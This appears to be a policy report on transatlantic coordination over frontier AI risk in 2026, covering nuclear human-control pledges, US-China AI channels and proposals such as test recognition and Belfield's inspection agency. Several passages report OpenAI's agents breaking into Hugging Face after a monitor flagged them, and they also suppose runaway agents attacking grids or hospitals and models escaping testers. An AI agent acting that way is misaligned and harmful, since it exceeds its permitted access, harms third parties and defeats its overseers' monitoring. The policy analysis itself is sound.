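According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form that people will control decisions about nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

| Year | Governments | What humans should control | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, United Kingdom, France | All actions critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons | Joint written statement |
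| 2024 | United States (Biden), China (Xi) | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts of a meeting |
| 2026 | United States (Trump), China (Xi) | Major military operations, according to an American official | Spoken account only |

The 2022 text is the strictest on nuclear weapons because it covers the information that leads to a decision. It would be hard to reconcile with a system in which AI alone selected which missile warnings reached the president. The narrower 2024 text requires a person to make the final decision, but that person could rely entirely on a machine's analysis.

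Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, which is a broader promise. Using a drone that picks out and attacks a single truck on its own would break the broader promise but perhaps not the one about major operations.

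Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China did say in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). That wording fits Bessent's version but is much vaguer and does not mention military operations. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

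These promises would be hard to verify. An inspector could see that an officer had pressed a button but not whether the officer had understood the machine's recommendation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that no method exists for verifying whether an advanced model's decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation. The promises are still useful, because an official who opposes automating a nuclear system can point to them. The United States, Britain and France also signed the most demanding one together, which is evidence against a deep transatlantic split.

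### What the disputes over AI law leave untouched

The most dangerous decisions are largely outside the transatlantic disputes over civil AI law. The EU's AI Act exempts military uses, and intelligence agencies have their own ways of sharing warnings. The United States, Britain and France each decide whether to use their own nuclear weapons. NATO members discuss nuclear policy in the Nuclear Planning Group, which France has chosen not to join and in which the EU's AI Office has no part. American and British generals could still talk to each other during a dispute between OpenAI and the European Commission over a fine.

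The separation is incomplete because a crisis may begin with an attack on a civilian power grid or bank, where civil rules and private companies matter most. Divisions between the allies might then make the crisis worse in four ways.

### Different tools, different assessments

Allies might reach different conclusions because they use different models. In the crisis questions from Jensen and colleagues, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. French officers using a Mistral model and American officers using an OpenAI model could therefore get conflicting advice about the same radar data. But a shared model wouldn't guarantee agreement, because a model often gives conflicting answers to the same question.

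Allies also disagree for reasons unrelated to AI. In early 2022, American and British officials were confident that Russia would invade Ukraine, while many French and German officials doubted it. The doubters were wrong, but shared software would not necessarily have changed their minds.

Using different tools also has an advantage, because they fail together less often. Suppose three allies each have a warning tool that is wrong 5% of the time. If they share one tool, all three are wrong 5% of the time. If they use different tools with unrelated errors, at least two are wrong at once only about 0.7% of the time, but the allies disagree about 14% of the time.

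Real models are trained on much of the same data, so their errors would overlap and the gain would be smaller. Disagreement between models is still useful when it makes someone check a false alarm. It becomes dangerous when there is no time to check, or when each government trusts its own tool too much to listen to the others. Chatham House argues that governments need trusted ways to assess risks and the ability to build consensus quickly when threats emerge. Buying every government the same model would not meet either need.

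### Weaker defences in Europe

European governments may have weaker cyber defences if they get the best American models late. In his CNBC interview, Bessent said American AI laboratories' lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. If he is right, an ally without access to American models lacks that defence. A hostile state could pick that ally as the easiest target, and other NATO members might then have to decide whether to defend it.

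This mechanism has the most evidence because delays such as ENISA's wait for Mythos 5 have happened. But no public evidence links that wait to a successful attack, and European defenders had other models in the meantime. The AI Act is also not known to have caused the delay.

### An adversary that exploits the split

A hostile state could try to turn the allies against one another, for example by attacking a European power grid and blaming a runaway American AI agent. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, some people would find the claim believable. If the developer's records were in California and the US government was slow to share them, European governments would have trouble refuting it. Some might refuse to support a response, and the attacker could conclude that it was safe to escalate.

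There is no public evidence that a state has done this. Similar efforts before AI had mixed results. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union encouraged opposition in Western Europe to new American nuclear missiles. Hundreds of thousands of people protested, many for their own reasons, but NATO began deploying the missiles in 1983 anyway. An ally that has argued about technology with the United States for years may still side with it against an attacker.

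The risk depends more on how quickly the allies share evidence than on how similar their laws are. Two governments with identical AI laws could still believe a false story if one of them kept the relevant records secret.

### Bargains between Washington and Beijing

The United States could also make agreements with China that affect Europe without consulting Europeans. According to GCSP, Bessent said in May 2026 that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. After Xi's state visit to Washington that September, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The next round of talks was due by November, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Xinhua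 gives much the same account in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

The U.S. and Chinese governments did not make clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what they would tell each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it AI. The two countries also agreed to speed up separate work on crisis communication between their armed forces (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

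A direct channel between the United States and China can make Europe safer, even without Europeans on it, if a quick message keeps either side from mistaking an accident for an attack. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 was also bilateral, and Europeans benefited because a war between the two could have destroyed their countries. France and Britain later got their own direct lines to Moscow.

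Washington might trade away something Europeans care about. The September summit also covered Russia and North Korea, and the leaders agreed that Iran should never have a nuclear weapon, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). With so many subjects under discussion, a concession on AI could be exchanged for something else, though there is no evidence that this happened. Chatham House describes the transatlantic alliance as turning into a "coalition of capabilities", based on exchanges of economic benefits instead of a common purpose. It adds that some scholars expect such a coalition to be stronger than one based on shared values.

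Europeans have no role in the published arrangements. Washington and Beijing both describe the channel as bilateral, and neither mentions allies, although Britain and France also have nuclear weapons. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese port's computers through a server in Rotterdam, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that it was an accident. Dutch officials might still be treating the break-in as an attack by a hostile state, and the published terms don't require Washington to correct them.

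## Which proposals would make coordination more reliable?

Coordination would become more reliable if the US government promised to warn named allied agencies before cutting off access to a model, and soon after learning of a serious danger. None of the main proposals includes exactly that promise. Several would have helped in only one of the three emergencies of 2026: the June directive, the July break-in at Hugging Face and the December cryptographic finding.

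### A transatlantic working group

The German Marshall Fund proposes a working group on frontier AI in which the United States and the EU would settle disputes about export controls before they cause more friction. In their 2025 trade deal, the two sides promised to pursue a cybersecurity agreement under which each would presumably accept the other's security tests for products such as routers. The working group would build on that agreement.

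The main argument for a new body is that the existing export control groups update their lists too slowly, because they have many members and decide by consensus. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, for instance, 42 countries, including Russia, have to agree on each change.

A working group would require little more than officials' time, although the United States would have to discuss decisions it now makes alone. The biggest problem is that the group would depend on an unfinished agreement that is part of a trade deal, and the United States proposed new tariffs on EU goods in November. Britain is not part of that deal, so it would need a separate invitation.

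### The AI chiefs' appeal at the G7

On 17 June 2026, five days after the directive against Anthropic's models, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI had lunch with the G7 leaders in Évian, France. The German Marshall Fund writes that all three called for a US-led coalition with binding rules. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* attributes the coalition proposal to Amodei and Hassabis, and says Altman wanted an international testing forum.

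Coalition members would get access to advanced models on agreed terms, keep advanced chips from adversaries, and work together on AI risks in cybersecurity, bioterrorism and intelligence. Hassabis wanted "a U.S.-led standards body" that cooperated closely with other democracies, and Amodei asked governments to "resist the temptation to splinter". The lunch produced no binding commitments.

The companies would benefit, since following one standard is cheaper than following many. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls the proposal "obviously self-serving" but recommends accepting it with two changes: governments and civil society should help write the standards, and someone should enforce them. One model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Countries that ignore its standards risk being blacklisted,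 which makes foreign banks wary of doing business there.

Members would lose chip sales to China and some freedom to write their own rules, and they would depend heavily on the coalition's leader. A blacklist can put pressure on a small country but hardly on the US, whose companies build the models and whose government cut off access in June. Zach Meyers of the think tank CERRE said the episode showed that other countries could end up in "an extremely vulnerable position" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, backed the coalition but had said days earlier that the shutdown showed a need to "build out and diversify".

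### What the governments did next

At the same summit, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Diplomats called the talks "delicate and evolving" in The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). President Macron promised a platform where democracies could define standards for frontier developers, according to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026).

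France, which chaired the G7 in 2026, proposed a high-level working group to evaluate the most advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, held two ministerial meetings on the idea, in September and October. The United States refused to sign a joint statement and asked the other six countries to wait for its own assessment (Κουνέλη, 2026, *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, citing Politico). A White House official said the group had no clear mandate and would create unnecessary bureaucracy. Le Hénanff suggested resuming the talks in December.

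Governments already have several AI forums, so the complaint about bureaucracy has some merit. But none of these forums is responsible for alerting allies quickly when an incident occurs. The United States had also just agreed to set up an incident channel with China, so it doesn't object to such channels in principle.

The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which France published on 9 November, commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It also describes progress on incident reporting and verification as urgent. Without American help, the signatories could agree on how to test a model but might have to wait until its public release to test it.

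### How mutual recognition of tests would work

Under mutual recognition, one government accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests. The EU and the United States already do this for inspections of many medicine factories, after each checked that the other's inspectors were good enough. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) propose that AI safety institutes recognise each other's work too. Companies would repeat fewer tests, and the EU's small AI Office could spend its time on other questions. The institutes would first have to match in four respects.

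1. **Threat models.** A threat model describes who might misuse an AI model, with what skills and tools, and to do what. American officials might test whether a model helps experts break into a military network, while the AI Office wants to know whether it helps amateurs break into a hospital. One result cannot answer both questions. The classified benchmarks in the June executive order could help with only one of the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice makes compulsory, cyber offence. The White House has also kept its wider testing framework secret, as Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported. The allies would need at least a confidential description of what the Americans had tested.

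2. **Test methods.** The testers would have to agree on tools, number of attempts, computing budget and scoring. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a hacking exercise on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Two honest institutes could therefore report 10% and 65% for the same model. They would also have to test the same version with the same safeguards. A result for Fable 5 says little about Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards.

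3. **Secure handling.** Each government has to trust that the other's testers will not leak the model or let it escape. The testers would need common rules on staff vetting, internet access and the reporting of accidents. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points to a scale by the research organisation RAND with five levels of protection against theft. The allies could require one of those levels for any laboratory that holds restricted access.

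4. **Access to the results.** A full report on a model's hacking abilities could help an attacker, and the AI Office could use it to fine the developer. The Americans might therefore share only a conclusion, such as "this model cannot complete the exercise". That would be too little for a regulator that had to defend a decision in court. A possible compromise is to show the full report to a few vetted testers on each side and give other officials a summary, with a rule on when the AI Office may use the evidence.

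The institutes could then test the same model separately, compare their results and investigate any differences. If the results matched across several models, they could start relying on each other's tests while keeping the right to repeat them.

The American side has enough access to models to take part. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had updated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. But the administration could decline to share the results, and in September it briefly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's testers. Recognition also creates a risk that one institute misses a dangerous ability and nobody checks again because everyone has accepted its result.

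### Direct links between Europe and American states

The German Marshall Fund also suggests that Europeans work directly with US states. It names the EU's AI Office, California's emergency services office and technology department, and the new oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services as possible partners. It advises Europeans to talk about catastrophic risk or cybersecurity, because "AI safety" has become a partisan phrase in Washington.

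GMF's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* also proposes a regular dialogue among EU, national and American state legislators, starting with children's safety and uses of AI that governments should forbid. An outside organisation would keep a shared collection of audits, transparency reports and results from adversarial tests. The idea came from a study tour by three state lawmakers from Utah, Virginia and Massachusetts. The dialogue would help legislators write better laws but would be too slow for an emergency.

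These links would require few resources. The AI Act restricts whom the Commission can give confidential information to, but state agencies that enforce AI laws more plausibly count as regulators than CAISI does. But California's law has no provision on sharing incident reports with foreign governments, so the state might have to amend it.

The main objection to agreements between U.S. states and foreign governments is that foreign policy belongs to the federal government. Trump has already told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and he could try to stop these agreements too. But when his first administration sued California over its shared carbon market with Quebec, a federal court sided with the state in 2020. An agreement to exchange incident reports would probably be easier to defend than a shared market.

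A federal regulator would be a better partner for the AI Office. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which makes such a regulator more likely, but Echikson and Bologa (2026) point out in *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* that Trump keeps his veto and most foreign policy powers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) sees a chance of a federal standard and closer ties to Europe but expects the patchwork of state laws to survive.

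### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes the most ambitious plan. It starts with national rules requiring companies that train very large models to assess the risks before training, protect the models from theft, and let outsiders test them before release. Governments could eventually refuse permission to train or release a dangerous model.

An international agency would then turn these national rules into common standards and check that countries followed them. Belfield models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities and also helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully. Inspectors could eventually visit data centres.

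A third institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, would let countries import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules. A registry would track the chips, much as governments track nuclear material. Finally, the United States, its allies and companies would train frontier models together in a few very secure facilities, starting with a pilot project.

The plan depends on chips, because a country or company that wants them has to accept inspections. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and Belfield considers a training run 10,000 times larger possible by 2030. Such a run would need a data centre with tens of millions of advanced chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people, at a total cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

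Critics of an atomic agency for AI say that governments disagree about the danger and that software is harder to inspect than uranium. Belfield replies that testing will produce evidence about the danger, and that huge data centres are easy to find even if the finished model is not. In the second reply, Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending mainly on ever more computing power, and accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if it did not. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since written that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so inspectors who watched only the largest training runs could miss some very capable models.

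Belfield also expects the plan to take years or decades. The plan dates from September 2024, and Trump has since revoked the US reporting requirement that its first step was meant to build on.

### Many networks or one central body?

Kerry and colleagues argue in their Brookings article for governing AI through many overlapping groups rather than putting one organisation in charge. This would work somewhat like the internet, where data can take another route when a cable breaks. Small groups of similar countries can move quickly, and others can adopt their ideas later. The G7's code of conduct for AI developers spread in this way.

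Events since the article appeared in February 2025 partly support its argument. The EU–US Trade and Technology Council stopped meeting, but the network of testing institutes and the British–American partnership continued. A single transatlantic body might have collapsed with the Council.

Duplicate meetings take up officials' time, and small countries cannot attend them all. They can also make it unclear who is responsible for acting. The comparison with the internet is weakest for access to models, because only one company has each unreleased model and one government can tell that company whom to exclude. When the White House made its request in September, Britain could not get the missing models through any other network.

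Overlapping networks are better at spreading warnings than at keeping secrets. If four independent channels each have a 60% chance of passing on a warning, the chance that at least one will is about 97%. But if each also has a 3% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak is about 11%.

### How the proposals would have fared in 2026

The table includes the French proposal for a G7 working group. It lists the parts of Belfield's plan separately because they would have had different effects. Its entries are based on the assumption that each body was working by June.

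| Proposal | Notice before the June directive? | Warning of the July break-in? | A settled answer on whom to tell in December? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transatlantic working group | Only with a duty to consult | Yes, for the US government | Possibly, for the EU |
| US-led coalition | Possibly, for members | Possibly, for members | Possibly, for members |
| G7 working group | No | Yes | Only if it covered discoveries |
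| Mutual recognition of tests | No | No | Only if it covered companies' own research |
| Links between the EU and US states | No | Yes, for California | No |
| Belfield's national rules and chip agreement | No | No | No |
| Belfield's inspection agency | No | Probably not | No |
| Belfield's allied partnership | Probably, for partners | Probably, for partners | Probably, for partners |
| Overlapping networks | No | Yes | No |

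#### The June directive

Most of the proposals would not have helped in June. The Commerce Department acted alone, so allied officials could not have learned of its plans from their usual contacts in other American departments. Better testing would not have helped either. The US government and Britain's AISI had both helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and the directive still came three days after the launch.

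A working group or coalition could have given notice only if Washington had promised to consult it. An agreed list of trusted organisations would have been even more useful, because Anthropic could have kept serving them if the directive had exempted them. Commerce exempted some trusted partners two weeks later. Such a list would also easily fit with the government's stated fear of Chinese and Russian military intelligence. The president could still remove an ally from the list in an emergency, but would have to do so openly.

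The allied partnership would make coordination more reliable because its members would own the models together. It would still need a rule against one member cutting off the others' access.

#### The July break-in

On 19 July OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause of the break-in, and it told the public two days later. Other governments would therefore have learned the cause at most two days sooner, even with a perfect system for sharing reports. The AI Office, which apparently heard before the public, could have told Washington through a working group or California through a direct link. A G7 group would have let it tell Britain, Canada and Japan as well.

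OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged its agents on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. If the rules had required developers to report suspicious behaviour as well as actual harm, governments might have had those two weeks to ask questions. Such a requirement would also produce many false alarms, and a small office might soon stop reading the reports.

The inspectors in Belfield's plan would probably have missed the attack. The plan's usage reports are meant to reveal secret training runs without disclosing what the computers are calculating, so misbehavior by agents in a permitted test could look like normal activity.

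#### The December finding

Arrangements that deal only with incidents would not have covered the December finding, so the allies would need a separate rule for discoveries. It could require the American government to give every ally the same practical advice on the same day, and to share the mathematics only with agencies that can check it and keep it secret.

Europe would also have to decide who should receive each message. ENISA could distribute the advice, but member states control national security, so the mathematics might go to a French or German agency instead. A US-EU working group could agree in advance on who receives what, but it could not force France to share what the French agency learned.

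The allied partnership does well again, because partners could write such a rule into their founding agreement. But it is the most expensive proposal and the furthest from being adopted. For the next few years, a working group with a list of trusted agencies and a rule on discoveries is a more realistic goal.

### Would a coalition of allies sharpen the rivalry with China?

A US-led coalition could make China less willing to cooperate. If the same countries write AI standards and block China's access to chips, Beijing has reason to see the standards as part of an attempt to hold it back. It might then hide accidents or rush models into use, and American companies could cite that rush as a reason to test less themselves. The AI chiefs' proposal carries this risk because it includes chip controls against adversaries. Macron also told reporters in Évian that better regulation was needed to keep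 frontier models from "an authoritarian regime".

Supporters can reply that the rivalry is older than these proposals, as the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Kerry and colleagues add that close allies can cooperate more deeply than larger groups, but that some problems, such as military AI, still need an agreement between Washington and Beijing. The allied partnership Belfield proposes would eventually seek agreements with adversaries too.

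Recent events partly support this reply. The United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains on 15 November 2026, and Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen four days later. But the Shenzhen talks produced only vague promises about AI, so they don't show that China would accept a much stronger coalition.

The objection is strong against new chip controls but fairly weak against common tests or incident warnings. Allies can agree on how many attempts a model gets at a hacking exercise without taking anything from China. They could also share some of their warnings with Beijing. If a runaway AI agent broke into hospitals in several countries, telling Chinese hospitals what to look for would reveal very little about how to build a better model.
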